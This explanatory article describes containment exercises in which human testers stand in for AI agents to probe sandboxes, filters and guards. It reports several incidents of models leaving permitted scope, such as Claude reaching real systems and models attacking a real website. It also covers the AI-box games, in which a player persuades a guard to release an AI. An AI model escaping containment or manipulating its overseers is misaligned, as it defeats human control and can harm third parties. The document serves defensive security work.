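# Containment exercises in which a security researcher takes the AI system's place: design, scope and known results

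## What does it mean to put a person in an AI system's position?

In some security tests of AI systems, a security researcher takes the AI's place. The researcher gets the tools, accounts and communication channels that the AI would have, and tries to reach something the AI should not be able to reach. The aim is to find weaknesses in the containment before the AI exploits them. Such tests matter mainly for AI agents, which run commands, edit files and call other programs instead of only answering questions.

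A software company might use an AI agent to write and test code. The agent works at a command line, a text window in which typed instructions operate a computer. It may read the company's code, install components from an approved internal store, and ask an engineer for permission to do anything else. It may not open connections to the wider internet. For the exercise, the company stops the agent and gives a researcher the same command line, account and permissions. Her task is to fetch one harmless page from an outside server that the company has set up as a target. If the page arrives, something that should have blocked the request did not. If she still hasn't got past the boundary after two days, the exercise has a null result. The company has learnt something from it, but it is hard to say how much.

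### The basic terms

Containment means the technical and organisational limits on what an AI system can reach or affect. A boundary is a single point where containment should stop the system. The boundaries in the example are the network filter, the account's permissions and the engineer who gives or refuses approval. The researcher is called the tester, and her starting position is the accounts, tools, network access, information and time she has at the outset.

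Technical containment usually begins with a sandbox, an isolated computing environment in which untrusted code, or an AI agent, runs. The *Sandbox* entry in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) includes a definition, dating from 2000, of an environment that restricts an application's permissions to an essential set and usually blocks access to the file system and the network. The entry's standard example is the Java applet, a small program that ran inside a web page. Applets could work under those limits, but a coding agent mostly cannot, because it needs files to edit and often some network access to fetch components. Its sandbox therefore has deliberate openings, and much of a tester's work consists of examining them.

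Engineers often build sandboxes from virtual machines. A virtual machine is a computer imitated in software, with its own operating system. It shares physical hardware with other virtual machines but should have no access to them. Outbound network access is the ability to start connections from inside the sandbox to outside it. A sandbox can block all incoming traffic and still leak data if it allows outgoing requests. Credentials are the passwords, keys and tokens that prove identity to a computer. An agent that finds someone else's credentials can gain that person's permissions, so containment has to cover what is inside the sandbox as well as its boundary.

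A misconfiguration is a mistake in setting up a boundary whose design is sound. NIST's 2008 *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* lists misconfigured settings first among the weaknesses that testers exploit, and describes them as usually easy to exploit.

A threat model describes who might attack, what they can do, and what needs protecting. In ordinary corporate security, the attacker is typically a criminal or a foreign intelligence service, and sometimes a disgruntled employee. In a containment exercise, the attacker in the threat model is the AI agent, working from an account the company gave it.

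The terms for the testing itself come from computer security, where practitioners use them loosely. NIST defines a penetration test as one in which assessors mimic real attacks to find ways around a system's security features, mostly by looking for combinations of weaknesses that give more access than any single weakness would. A red team is a group authorized to attack a system so that its owner can find and fix weaknesses; NIST's *red team* entry adds that the team should also demonstrate what works for the defenders. SpecterOps' *How We Think about Red Teaming* (2026), an article by a security firm, criticizes vendors for now applying the term to almost anything, and distinguishes red teaming from penetration testing by whether the testers try to avoid detection. SpecterOps' penetration testers do not try to hide, because hiding slows the search for weaknesses. Its red teams hide from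 the defenders, who do not know they are there, so that the client learns whether its staff would notice a real attacker.

Both SpecterOps services start from an assumed breach, meaning that the attacker is already inside when the test begins. SANS, a security training organisation, describes the same set-up as a tester working on the client's systems with an authorised user's access, to simulate a compromised machine or a rogue insider.

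### Two neighbouring kinds of test

Among AI developers, "red teaming" often means typing hostile prompts at a model to make it produce text or actions that its developer has forbidden. The person attacks the model from outside, in the role of a user, and a success exposes a flaw in the model's training or in the filters on its input and output. In a containment exercise, the person takes the model's place and attacks the systems around it, so the model need not be running. How well a model resists hostile prompts does not determine how well its sandbox is built.

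Evaluators can also tell a model to try to break out of its own sandbox. The outcome then depends on the model's skill and willingness as much as on the sandbox. If the model fails, evaluators cannot readily tell whether the sandbox stopped it, it lacked the ability, or it did not really try. Using a human tester removes some of that ambiguity but has a drawback, discussed below.

### Where the method comes from

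The underlying problem predates AI agents by decades. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how a computer user could run somebody else's program without it passing the user's data to the program's owner. He listed the routes the data might take. The program can store the data until its owner next calls it, write the data to a file, or send a message. There are also less obvious routes. The program's bill has to reach its owner, so the amount on the bill can carry a little information. The program can also vary the load it places on the machine in a pattern that another program observes. Lampson called this last kind of channel covert because it was not intended for passing information at all.

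If a confined program keeps no memory between calls, forbidding it to call any other program would stop every leak. Lampson dismissed this rule, called total isolation, as impractical, because even innocuous requests to the operating system can leak information and would have to be banned. He proposed instead that a confined program may call programs the user trusts, and that any other program it calls must be confined too. The user determines what goes into bills and covert channels, and the operating system enforces the choice. Enforcement may take a great deal of resources, and a user who can accept some leakage may prefer to limit its rate.

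Much of this carries over to AI agents. An agent in total isolation would be useless for most of the work people want from it. An internal component store or chat service that the agent may call becomes part of the containment problem, even if nobody thought of it as a boundary. Lampson conceded that there was unlikely to be a rigorous way to identify every channel in even a moderately complex system. This is probably the best short argument for sending in a tester, because if the designers cannot list every route, somebody should look for the ones they missed. It also limits how much a tester's failure to find a route can prove. Lampson's problem was narrower than today's in that he worried about information getting out, whereas an AI agent might also act outside its sandbox, for instance by running programs on other machines.

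Assumed-breach testing supplied the practical procedure. The name is newer than the practice, which NIST described in 2008 as internal testing. Assessors take on the identity of a trusted insider, or of an attacker who has got past the outer defences. They normally receive a general user's access and the information such a user would have, then try to gain more access. A tester standing in for an AI agent starts from nearly the same position, with the agent's access and information in place of the user's. SpecterOps argues for starting inside because breaking in can use up much of an engagement and leave the more important questions unanswered. For an AI agent, there is no break-in to simulate because the company installed it and gave it an account.

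Having a person play the machine is an idea from a different field, computer interface design. Researchers there call it a Wizard of Oz study, after the man behind the screen in L. Frank Baum's novel. Kelley (1984), in *An Iterative Design Methodology for User-Friendly Natural Language Information Applications*, used it to build a calendar program that took instructions in ordinary English. Participants believed they were typing to a computer that understood them. In the first round, Kelley sat in another room, intercepted their messages and played the entire system himself. He then wrote a first language processor based on what they had typed. Over 15 further sessions he stepped in only where the program went wrong, and he improved it after each session until he rarely had to intervene. Six new participants then used the program without his help, and it handled between 86 and 97 percent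 of their requests correctly, depending on how strictly one counts.

### Why use a person

As Kelley's first round shows, one advantage is that a person can play a system that does not exist yet. *Design by simulation*, part of a 1997 handbook on spoken dialogue systems, describes designers as stuck in a circle, because they need to know how people talk to a machine in order to build it but cannot know until they have built it. Similarly, a company preparing containment for its next model wants to know whether the boundaries will hold before the model exists, and a capable person can already test them.

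Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and a model might also do less than its best in a test without anyone noticing. A professional tester tries hard because that is her job. Afterwards she can explain what she attempted, what nearly worked and where she gave up. SpecterOps gives its clients a narrative of the attacker's path, with a timeline and root causes. A log of a model's commands can supply the timeline, but the model's own account of its reasons is less reliable. The tester might not report truthfully either, but her employer and professional reputation give some reason to trust her, and the organisers can compare her account with the session logs.

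A person can also follow rules of engagement, the written limits on what the tester may do and when the exercise stops. These matter because the systems under test are often in real use. NIST warns that penetration testing can damage or disable systems, and that experienced testers reduce this risk but do not eliminate it. Tests conducted without the IT staff's knowledge usually stop when the tester reaches a certain level of access or when the next step would cause serious damage. A tester can understand a rule like "stop once you could open the customer database, and do not open it". A company can give a model the same rule, but part of its concern is that the model might not obey it.

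### A person is not a model

The main doubt about the method is that the tester may behave quite unlike the system she replaces. Wizard of Oz researchers met this problem early. In *Wizard of Oz Studies*, Dahlbäck, Jönsson and Ahrenberg (1993) pointed out that people, unlike computers, are flexible, type slowly and make small slips. To hide these differences, they wrote special software for the person behind the screen, with about 40 pages of ready-made text in one application. Some applications took 20 to 40 pilot studies before the imitation satisfied them. Language models are flexible and do make slips, so of these differences only the one in speed remains.

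*Design by simulation* derives conditions from such experience. A person must be able to imitate the system realistically within human limits, and the organisers need a detailed specification of how the system will behave. A containment exercise meets neither condition fully, because one tester cannot issue commands at a machine's pace or work as hundreds of copies at once, and nobody can specify in advance how a future model will try to escape. The handbook also requires that the participants keep believing in the machine. The exercise meets this condition more easily where the defence is a network filter, which treats a request the same way whoever typed it. Monitoring software that looks for unusual behaviour is a harder case, since a person's slow and irregular typing may itself look unusual.

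It is therefore safer to treat the tester as a substitute attacker than as a simulation of the model. Her results can mislead in two ways. She may get out by a route that no current model would find, so the company repairs something earlier than it had to. Or she may miss a route that a model later finds, which is more dangerous because her failure to get out has reassured the company. Limited time makes this second error more likely, since, as NIST observes, testers work to a schedule while real attackers can take as long as they need.

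### Guard, boundary or organisation

Exercises differ widely in what they test, and results from one kind do not transfer to another. NIST says an assessor can test a network, a system, a procedure or a person, among other things. For AI containment, it is useful to distinguish between tests of the human guard, the technical boundary and the whole organisation.

The human guard is someone who can grant a request or let the system out. The tester tries to persuade or deceive the guard, which security testers call social engineering. In the AI-box experiments, for example, one person plays a confined AI and another plays its gatekeeper. The result depends heavily on who the guard is and what is at stake for him, so success against one guard is weak evidence of how another would respond.

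A technical boundary is a sandbox wall, a network filter or a set of permissions. Findings about these boundaries are the most solid because other people can usually repeat them. A misconfigured filter, for example, will keep letting the same request through until somebody fixes it. The findings are also narrow, since a sound filter implies little about the credentials the agent can reach.

A test of an organisation covers its people and routines as well as its technology, including whether anyone notices the intrusion and what they do next. CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* describes how the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency simulated an attack on a critical infrastructure organisation, at its request, to assess how well it detected and responded to intruders. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, did something similar with AI developers for its *Frontier Risk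 Report (February to March 2026)*. It assessed the companies rather than single models, and asked whether AI agents inside them had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", its term for agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. Its evidence included an exercise at the AI company Anthropic in which a tester, according to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, was instructed to imagine himself as an evil version of Claude, the company's model.

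Findings about an organisation depend more on circumstances than findings about a filter do. Staff who expect a test are more alert than usual, so NIST considers unannounced tests a better measure of everyday security, although they cost more and find fewer weaknesses. A single exercise can also give opposite results for different targets. For example, the researcher at the command line might get her page through the filter, only for a security engineer to ring ten minutes later and ask what that account is doing. The filter has failed, but the organisation has responded well. The company needs to know both results because changes that fix one would not fix the other.

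## How is such an exercise designed and run?

The organisers of an exercise have to decide beforehand whether they want to learn about the filter, the staff who watch it, or both, because most of their other decisions depend on that one. They have no standard design to copy, so for now they borrow from ordinary security testing and from evaluations in which a model does the attacking. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) sets out a plan by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) to work out good practice with developers, which could later inform formal standards.

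In a hypothetical example, a company trains a coding model in a sandbox, where the model attempts programming tasks many thousands of times. The company wants to know whether its next model could escape the sandbox, so it hires two testers, who work separately for ten working days each.

### The claim under test

The company first writes down what it believes about its containment, specifically enough that the testers could prove it wrong. For example, it might claim that an agent with the training account cannot exchange data with any machine outside the sandbox except the internal component store. "The sandbox is secure" is too vague to test. *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf, 2026) similarly argues that useful penetration tests in general establish whether an attacker with particular abilities, access and constraints can achieve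 a particular objective. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025), a paper on testing models for dangerous capabilities, also starts test design with the threat model.

If the company claimed instead, for instance, that its security staff would notice an escape within an hour, it would need to test the organisation, with the staff at work and unwarned. It could also make no claim and ask the testers to report anything that worries them. An open brief like this can reveal weaknesses that nobody had thought to make claims about, but finding nothing then means very little, because it is unclear what the testers examined.

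An open brief does not guarantee a wide search either. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) examined six published exercises in which people tried to make AI models misbehave. Some testers who were short of time kept returning to one kind of risk because harmful output was easy to get there. Handpicked experts usually had looser limits and explored risks in more detail. Containment testers have the same incentive to stay where findings come easily, so organisers may want to divide the sandbox into parts and set a minimum time for each.

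TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, an article by the head of the software vendor Coder, describes one possible way to divide containment into layers. The taxonomy, still under community review, has seven: isolation of the computer itself, limits on resources, files, network, credentials, control over actions, and the ability to see what the agent did. It also grades how firmly each layer holds. Some limits work only if the program in the sandbox cooperates. Others bind the program, but an operator can change them. Stronger ones cannot be reversed once the operating system has applied them. A company can find out without hiring anyone whether a containment claim rests on a limit that the agent can ignore.

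### The starting position and the marker

In the invented case, both testers start with the same account, tools and task files that the model would have. The company could give them less, such as a network connection but no account. This would test the outermost boundary, though getting past it might use up the ten days. The company could also give them more access. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team was receiving "employee-like access" to assess risks there. A tester who starts as an employee can examine procedures that an outsider never sees, but she may get out through something that no agent can open. Her success would then show a weakness in the company without showing that an agent could exploit it.

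The actual starting position can also differ from the planned one. In 2026 AISI had OpenAI models attack a cyber range, a simulated company network for security exercises. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), a network misconfiguration let the models reach protected internal services without first compromising the machines meant to block access to them. The models still had to defeat the services themselves. Organisers can reduce this risk by logging in as the tester before the first day and checking what the account can reach.

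The goal should be a harmless marker, such as a file with a line of random text, which the company puts where the agent should be unable to read it. Quoting the text is evidence that the tester reached the file, and reading it does no damage. Reaching a real asset, such as customer records, might impress the company's management more, but it would be an actual breach of the kind the exercise is meant to prevent.

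A marker tests only the routes that lead to it. AISI's models had to recover one administrator's credential, and AISI listed this narrow goal among the caveats to its results. A marker placed just beyond the network filter tests that filter. If the marker is behind several boundaries, a null result may not reveal that the first one failed. Organisers can place several markers at different depths to measure how far the researcher gets.

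Security contests also use hidden pieces of text as goals, and call them flags. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, explains that AISI moved to custom ranges partly because such contests lack realism and complexity and represent defensive monitoring poorly. A contest player who sets off every alarm on the way to the flag scores as well as one who goes unnoticed. Organisers of a containment exercise should therefore record which alarms go off as well as whether the researcher reaches the marker.

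The two testers also report any weakness they find, which the company defines as anything that gives the agent more access or information than the design allows, whether or not it leads to the marker. The testers must demonstrate each weakness, because otherwise they could lengthen their lists with guesses. Allahbakhsh and colleagues warn that a misconfiguration or an exposed service is not a compromise until someone shows that an attacker could use it under realistic assumptions.

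### Making a person work like a model

A model in a sandbox can act only through the tools its operators have given it. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* describes the usual arrangement, in which the model calls a tool and the system carries out the action inside the sandbox. The tester should work through the same tools. An ordinary remote desktop might let her copy files in and out, which the model cannot do. But a model has absorbed a great deal of public technical documentation in training. Letting the tester read such material on a separate computer roughly makes up for this, as long as she transfers nothing from it into the sandbox except by typing.

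Organisers have to decide whether the researcher may use an AI assistant, a question Feffer and colleagues include in their list for planning red-team exercises. With an assistant, she will probably cover more ground, but the result then applies to a person and a model working together. AISI noted that its attacking agents could likewise have achieved better results with a human steering them.

A tester's memory is hard to match to the model's. A model may start each session knowing only its instructions and the files it can read, whereas a person remembers earlier sessions. The company can require her to work from notes kept inside the sandbox, but she will still remember what she saw. For this reason, a former employee is a poor choice of tester unless the organisers record what she already knew. Strict limits on memory can also make the exercise too easy for the defenders, because many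 AI agents keep notes of their own.

The rules of an exercise cannot make a tester work as fast as a model. In AISI's range, the OpenAI model GPT-6.2 Astra needed a median of 15.4 hours to reach its goal and used 73.1 million tokens, the fragments of text that language models process. A tester who works ten eight-hour days has about five times as long, but nobody could read or type that much text in that time. She can make up part of the difference by writing scripts for repetitive work, but she still cannot match the number of attempts a model can make. Irregular, a company that tests models for AI developers, typically runs thousands of simulations before a model's release. Its paper *Addressing Recent Incidents* reports that models took unintended action against real systems in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations. Two testers provide only two attempts, so they have little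 chance of showing what a model would do once in 10,000 attempts.

The tester should also make no use of her physical presence. She may not enter the server room, plug in a device or read a password off a colleague's screen. If the agent can message engineers, she can too, from the agent's account. Without this limit, the exercise becomes an ordinary test of defences against a malicious employee.

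Each of these limits makes a researcher's success better evidence that a model could succeed, but makes a failure less reassuring. A company that wants to know whether a current agent could get out should apply them strictly. A company that wants to find as many weaknesses as possible before a stronger model arrives can drop most of them, but it should keep the ban on physical presence because a software agent can't enter the building.

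### How much the tester knows

The company must also decide how much to tell the tester. It can give her its network diagrams, configuration files and list of known problems, or show her only what a model would see from inside the sandbox. With full documentation, she can spend her time testing boundaries instead of locating them. If she still cannot get out, that is stronger evidence of containment than the same result from a tester without the documentation. If she does get out, the company has a weakness to repair but cannot conclude that an agent would have found it. If she has only the model's view, an escape is better evidence of what an agent could do, but a failure to escape may mean only that ten days were too short to learn the layout.

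The model's view can still reveal a lot. AISI placed an agent called OpenClaw on its own research platform, blocked outside network access except to language models, and told the agent to find out how and why it had been deployed. The agent identified AISI, worked out the operator's full name, mapped part of the institute's cloud infrastructure in detail, and reconstructed a timeline of the institute's research. Organisers who give a tester "only what the model would see" should therefore check what that includes, preferably from inside the sandbox.

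A METR staff member spent three weeks testing some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems (METR, 2026). He had substantial access to internal information, and employees were available to answer his questions. Findings from such an exercise show what a well-informed attacker could do.

The invented company uses both approaches in turn. For the first five days, the testers see only what the model would see, and on the sixth they receive the documentation. The log then shows which weaknesses they found without it. The documentation comes second because the testers cannot unlearn it.

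### Live system or replica

The company also has to choose whether to test the system in daily use or a replica built for the exercise. Testers can risk damaging a replica without interrupting anyone's work, but a replica differs from the original. AISI's range had automated protection on its machines but no security staff to respond to an attack. A built-in Windows protection for credentials was off because it did not work well in the simulated set-up, and the software updates dated from before September 2026. These gaps made the network easier to attack than a well-defended original would have been.

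Other differences can make a replica harder to attack. Help Net Security notes that the range was small, with no real users and none of the old, half-forgotten systems that accumulate in most companies. Such users and systems often supply an attacker with credentials. An escape from a replica may therefore not work on the original, and a failure to escape may not carry over either. Organisers should list the differences and consider whether each one helps the tester or the defence.

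Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that how a company runs and supervises a model often matters as much to the risk as the model's own properties do. For example, monitoring may not cover every deployment, or the company may respond badly to worrying behaviour. This is a reason to test the real organisation, because a replica of its computers leaves these problems out. But a live test needs tighter rules, which weaken a null result because the rules, rather than the containment, may have stopped the tester. A live system also changes from week to week, so a second tester may face different boundaries from the first. The invented company chooses a replica because its claim concerns a technical boundary.

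### Scope and permission

The scope of an exercise is the set of systems, people and actions it covers. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, a commentary for buyers of AI tests, lists what security teams normally write down: the targets, the excluded systems, the credentials, the stop conditions, what to do if the test reaches production data (live business data), and how long to keep the evidence.

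Each exclusion limits what the exercise can show. Organisers might exclude the component store, for example, because the whole company uses it and a careless tester could disrupt other teams. A null result would then not cover the one service that the sandbox deliberately connects to. The invented company avoids this problem by building a copy of the store into the replica.

The organisers must decide which staff may be deceived, who will know about the exercise, and whether private accounts and devices are off limits, as they normally should be. If the engineer who approves the agent's requests is out of scope, the exercise does not test human approval. A stand-in who knows about the exercise would test the written procedure, but probably not how a busy engineer normally behaves.

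The company can authorise an attack on its own network, but not on third parties such as the cloud provider from which it rents computers, the public libraries from which its store takes components, or a stranger's website that happens to be reachable. In an opinion piece of July 2026, Blanchette calls it a strict rule in security that testing begins with authorisation and a defined scope, and adds that good intentions do not grant permission to break into anyone else's systems. A third party's staff could not distinguish the test from a crime and would have to investigate it as one, and in many countries the test might well be illegal.

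If a route leads into a service the company rents, the company needs the provider's written consent for the tester to continue. Without it, she must stop where that service begins and should report the route as open up to that point. She should not report a null result, because she stopped to follow a rule, and no containment boundary had blocked her.

A carefully written scope does not help if the environment differs from its description. In one of Irregular's evaluations, a fictional company's name happened to match a real internet domain, and in a handful of runs models attacked the real site. A person in the model's place might have noticed sooner that the site was real, but she would have started from the same misleading name. Irregular now recommends checking names again before every run, because people keep registering new domains.

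### The referee, stop conditions and the log

The exercise needs a referee to answer questions about scope, decide whether a finding counts, and call a halt. The engineer who built the sandbox knows it best but may be inclined to dismiss findings. The testers' firm may be inclined to count generously, since a long list helps justify its fee. A competent outsider with no stake in the result avoids both problems. Anthropic says that evaluators need expertise and independence, among other things, and should not hold shares in the company they evaluate. Independence is hard to achieve, however. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that outside evaluators lack a uniform set of rules and face possible conflicts of interest with the companies they assess. Setting the counting rules before the exercise starts at least makes them harder to bend later. The referee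 needs the full documentation to judge the findings, even when the testers do not have it.

A tester should stop if she meets production data, reaches a third party or sees signs of damage. She should also stop if a real security incident begins, because the defenders would not be able to tell her traces from those of the incident. Whether she should stop on reaching the marker is less clear. If the exercise ends there, the company can repair the route she found but won't know whether there were others. Continuing takes longer but produces a fuller list. When a safety rule cuts off a promising route, the referee can tell the tester to assume that the next step worked and carry on from there. The report should mark everything after that point as conditional on that assumption.

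The organisers should monitor a tester's network connections themselves, because a tester who mistakes a real website for part of the exercise has no reason to stop. Blanchette observes that human testers recognise when to stop, but this is true only where they can see the exercise's boundary.

The log should record every command and response with its time, the filter's decisions, and the referee's rulings. This takes more work than listing only the findings, but after a null result the failed attempts are the main evidence of what the tester examined. Without them, nobody can tell whether a boundary held or she never tried it. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) recommends tamper-evident records for AI agents, with personal information removed where necessary. The same kind of record suits a human tester, who should not be able to edit the log from inside the sandbox.

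SC Media's commentary also recommends keeping a dated record of the set-up for each run, including the version of the environment and the network rules actually in force. If someone discovers three months later that the environment was misconfigured, the company can tell which results to discard. The log also contains working attack routes. Irregular advises organisations to agree in advance on how to share such evidence with each other.

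### Repair and retest

A company can repair each weakness as soon as the tester reports it or wait until the exercise ends. On a live system, it should not leave a serious weakness open for the sake of the exercise. On a replica, repairs can wait. If there are two testers, they should wait, because a repair made partway through would mean the two were testing different sandboxes.

Feffer and colleagues suggest deciding who is responsible for each repair and how to judge whether it worked. The simplest check is for the referee to repeat the tester's steps. If the steps now fail, that route is closed, but a small variation might still succeed, because the repair may block one request without fixing the underlying cause. A new tester who looks for variations provides better evidence but costs more.

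### What Anthropic asked of outside evaluators

In August 2026, after Claude models had reached real computer systems from a misconfigured test environment, Anthropic asked every outside organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to adopt a set of practices (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). The company admitted that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It also noted that cyber evaluations reward persistence and creativity in getting around obstacles, and that evaluators run them many thousands of times. AISI made comparable changes to its own tests after an incident. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) lists tighter control of internet access, live monitoring and a review of how AISI designs evaluations.

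Anthropic wants evaluators to use a hardened sandbox with no internet access by default and to verify the configuration before every evaluation. The only permitted connection is to the model's own interface, and the keys for it are kept outside the sandbox. When a human tester takes the model's place, the line from her keyboard replaces that connection and needs the same care. The configuration must still be verified, but this is complicated because the isolation is itself under test. If engineers correct every setting the evening before, the testers face a better configured sandbox than the model does. The organisers should therefore correct faults in the outer limits that protect everyone else, but only record the state of the boundary under test.

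Before an evaluation, Anthropic also wants the model to probe the sandbox for weaknesses, ideally inside a second sandbox. This nested setup also suits human testers working on a replica, because they can breach the inner sandbox without causing harm. AISI has published tools for building such an outer sandbox along with SandboxEscapeBench, its test of whether models can break out. However, a tester who escapes the inner sandbox finds little to do in the outer one, so the exercise provides little evidence of how far an escape could spread. A live system usually has no outer sandbox, so the rules of engagement have to prevent harm instead.

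Evaluators should also confirm that the task is solvable in principle. Anthropic explains that agents facing an unreachable target often look for other ways to complete the task, and so are more likely to leave the permitted scope. A company running a containment exercise can hardly confirm that a route to the marker exists, since it hopes there is none, but it can confirm that the marker is online and that someone with legitimate access can read it. Otherwise a null result might only mean that a server was switched off. The company could also plant a weakness of known difficulty and see whether the testers find it.

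Anthropic asks for limits to be written as instructions ("You should not access the internet") and not as statements of fact ("You do not have internet access"). In the reported incidents, Claude had been told that it had no internet access when it did, which may have led it to doubt whether the systems it saw were real. Some experimental evidence supports telling models the rules. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) tested models on routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes. Simple measures, including a description of the sandbox and its rules, reduced how often the models reached outside by up to 96 percent, though that figure does not isolate the effect of the wording.

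The distinction between rules and claims is at least as useful for a human tester. Her job is to try to disprove claims such as "The sandbox has no internet access." If the organisers list this one as a rule, she may assume that an open connection is part of the exercise. They should list it as a claim and instruct her to stop and call the referee if she reaches the public internet.

The monitoring needs some adaptation when a researcher takes the model's place. Anthropic wants a monitor to follow the model's reasoning, actions and network activity, alert a human when the model leaves the scope, and end the run. Organisers can watch a researcher's actions and network activity, but they depend on her notes for her reasoning. They should also keep their monitor separate from the company's own defences, so that they can tell from the log which of the two stopped her.

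### The example on paper

The invented company's scope sheet might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim under test | An agent with the training account cannot exchange data with any machine outside the sandbox except the component store |
| Environment | Replica of the training sandbox, inside a second sandbox without internet access; list of known differences attached |
| Starting position | The agent's account, tools and task files; no other credentials |
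| Marker | Random text on a server outside the inner sandbox but inside the outer one |
| Time | Ten working days for each tester; no contact between them |
| Limits | The agent's command channel only; notes stay in the sandbox; scripts allowed; no AI assistant; no physical access |
| Information | Days 1 to 5: what the model would see. Days 6 to 10: full documentation |
| In scope | Sandbox, network filter, account permissions, copy of the component store |
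| Out of scope | Original training system, other teams' machines, all staff, cloud provider, every other third party |
| Referee | Outside security engineer with full documentation and no stake in the company |
| Stop and call the referee | On any contact with the internet, real data or an out-of-scope system, or any sign of damage |
| After reaching the marker | Report it, then continue looking for other routes |
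| Repairs | After both testers have filed their reports |

Each tester fills in one form per weakness. The form names only the class of weakness, and the steps stay in the restricted log. One of the first tester's forms might read:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Reference | Tester A, weakness 7 |
| Found | Day 4, before the documentation was available |
| Class | Credentials |
| Effect | Read access to a service that the agent should not be able to use |
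| Demonstrated | Yes; the referee repeated it |
| Progress towards the marker | One step; the next boundary held |
| Alarm | None |
| Same weakness reported by the other tester | Yes (referee completes) |
| Repair | Responsible team and deadline |
| Retest | Referee repeats the steps; a new tester looks for variations |

After ten days, tester A has reported 12 weaknesses and tester B has reported 10. The referee finds that 6 appear on both lists, which leaves 16 different weaknesses. Neither tester has reached the marker.

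The number 6 depends on how the referee compares the lists. Tester A may report a credential that the agent can read, while tester B reports the loose file permission that exposed it. The referee treats two reports as one weakness if a single repair would remove both. A stricter rule would give a smaller overlap and a longer combined list. The choice matters because the overlap is later used to estimate how many weaknesses both testers missed.

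The two testers worked separately, so neither could try the other's findings. A credential from A's list might open a service from B's, and the two together might lead to the marker. The company should let them pool their results and try again, but only after both have filed their reports, because sharing findings earlier would distort the overlap between their lists.

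## What happened when people played an AI trying to talk its way out?

The invented company put all its staff out of scope, so neither tester could try to talk an engineer into opening the sandbox. The AI-box experiments test only the human guard, and the tester may only talk. Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, ran the first two in 2002 and played the AI himself. Other people have since played the game and published their results.

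### The claim and the rules

In *AI-Box Experiments*, a message to a mailing list, Yudkowsky (2002) presented the dispute as a dialogue. One speaker wants to keep an advanced AI in sealed hardware, with a single communications channel to its programmers, until they are convinced it is safe. The other replies that an AI cleverer than any human would persuade them to let it out. The first speaker cannot imagine how, since he could always say no. The second offers a bet in which he will play the AI and the sceptic will play the guard (the "gatekeeper"). They will type to each other in a private chat channel for at least two hours. If the guard has not let the AI out by the end, the second speaker will pay him $10.

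The first two runs had no agreed rules apart from secrecy and the two-hour minimum. Yudkowsky wrote a full protocol afterwards. He says he had voluntarily followed its rules for the AI player during those runs, and that he wished he had thought to specify the guard's rules earlier.

Under this protocol, the AI player may lie, and may promise or threaten anything within the story. He may not offer the guard real money or make real threats. He wins only if the guard knowingly and voluntarily releases the AI, so tricking the guard into typing the words does not count.

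The guard has to stay in the conversation for the agreed time and may not consult friends. He has the power and the right to release the AI. He can refuse for any reason or none, and he may drop out of character. If he tests the AI within the story, for instance by reading its source code, the AI player decides what he finds. The guard settles any dispute about the rules.

Afterwards, the players may reveal only the outcome unless both agree to share more. Yudkowsky suggests that they publicly announce the run and its stakes beforehand, and that the loser report the result.

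The game's definition of release fits today's AI agents poorly. If the guard lets the AI fetch web pages through a connection meant only for reading, the guard has not yet lost, although Yudkowsky accepts that a real AI could obviously use the connection to escape. An engineer who approved the same connection for a coding agent would have opened a containment boundary, so a guard can win the game despite allowing what a company would call a containment failure.

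### Yudkowsky's five runs

Yudkowsky described all five of his runs in his essay *Shut up and do the impossible!* (2008).

| Run | Date | Guard | Stakes | Result for the AI player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | March 2002 | Nathan Russell | Yudkowsky pays $10 if he stays in | Got out |
| 2 | July 2002 | David McFadzean | Yudkowsky pays $20 if he stays in | Got out |
| 3 | 2008 or earlier | Not named in the essay | Thousands of dollars, exact sum not given | Got out |
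| 4 | 2008 or earlier | Not named in the essay | Thousands of dollars, exact sum not given | Stayed in |
| 5 | 2008 or earlier | Not named in the essay | Thousands of dollars, exact sum not given | Stayed in |

The second guard knew that the first had let Yudkowsky out, but he still said that he could not imagine anything even a superhuman AI could say to change his mind.

Yudkowsky's stated policy was to play only against people who advocated boxing an AI and could not imagine losing. He relaxed it for the last three runs because the challengers, who seemed merely curious, offered sums such as $5,000 if he could get out, and the money tempted him. He checked that they could afford to lose it. He stopped after two defeats because he did not like the person he turned into when he started to lose.

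### Runs by other people

Tuxedage, in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, reports two victories, only one of which was an escape. In the first game Tuxedage was the guard and kept the AI player in. In the second Tuxedage played the AI and got out. *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* is another guard's account of releasing the AI.

Two people who played the AI have published accounts of losing. In *Gatekeeper victory AI box reflection* (2022), one describes preparing a new strategy that failed against the guard. In *I played as AI in AI box and it was generally frustrating*, the other reports losing to an anonymous guard, who found the game uninteresting.

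These five later games ended in two releases and three refusals. There may have been another release in 2002. A participant in *The AI Box Experiment*, a discussion on a role-playing game's forum, reports second-hand that someone other than Yudkowsky also succeeded.

### How much the results can support

The essay *What The Lord of the Rings Teaches Us About AI Alignment* notes with surprise that the AI player "seems to win about half the time". Yudkowsky's three escapes in five games and the two in five above do add up to half, but the figure means very little. Players choose whether to publish, and nobody knows how many games went unreported. Even if Yudkowsky's five guards had been a random sample of people, the 95 percent confidence interval for his success rate would run from about 15 to 95 percent. He calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

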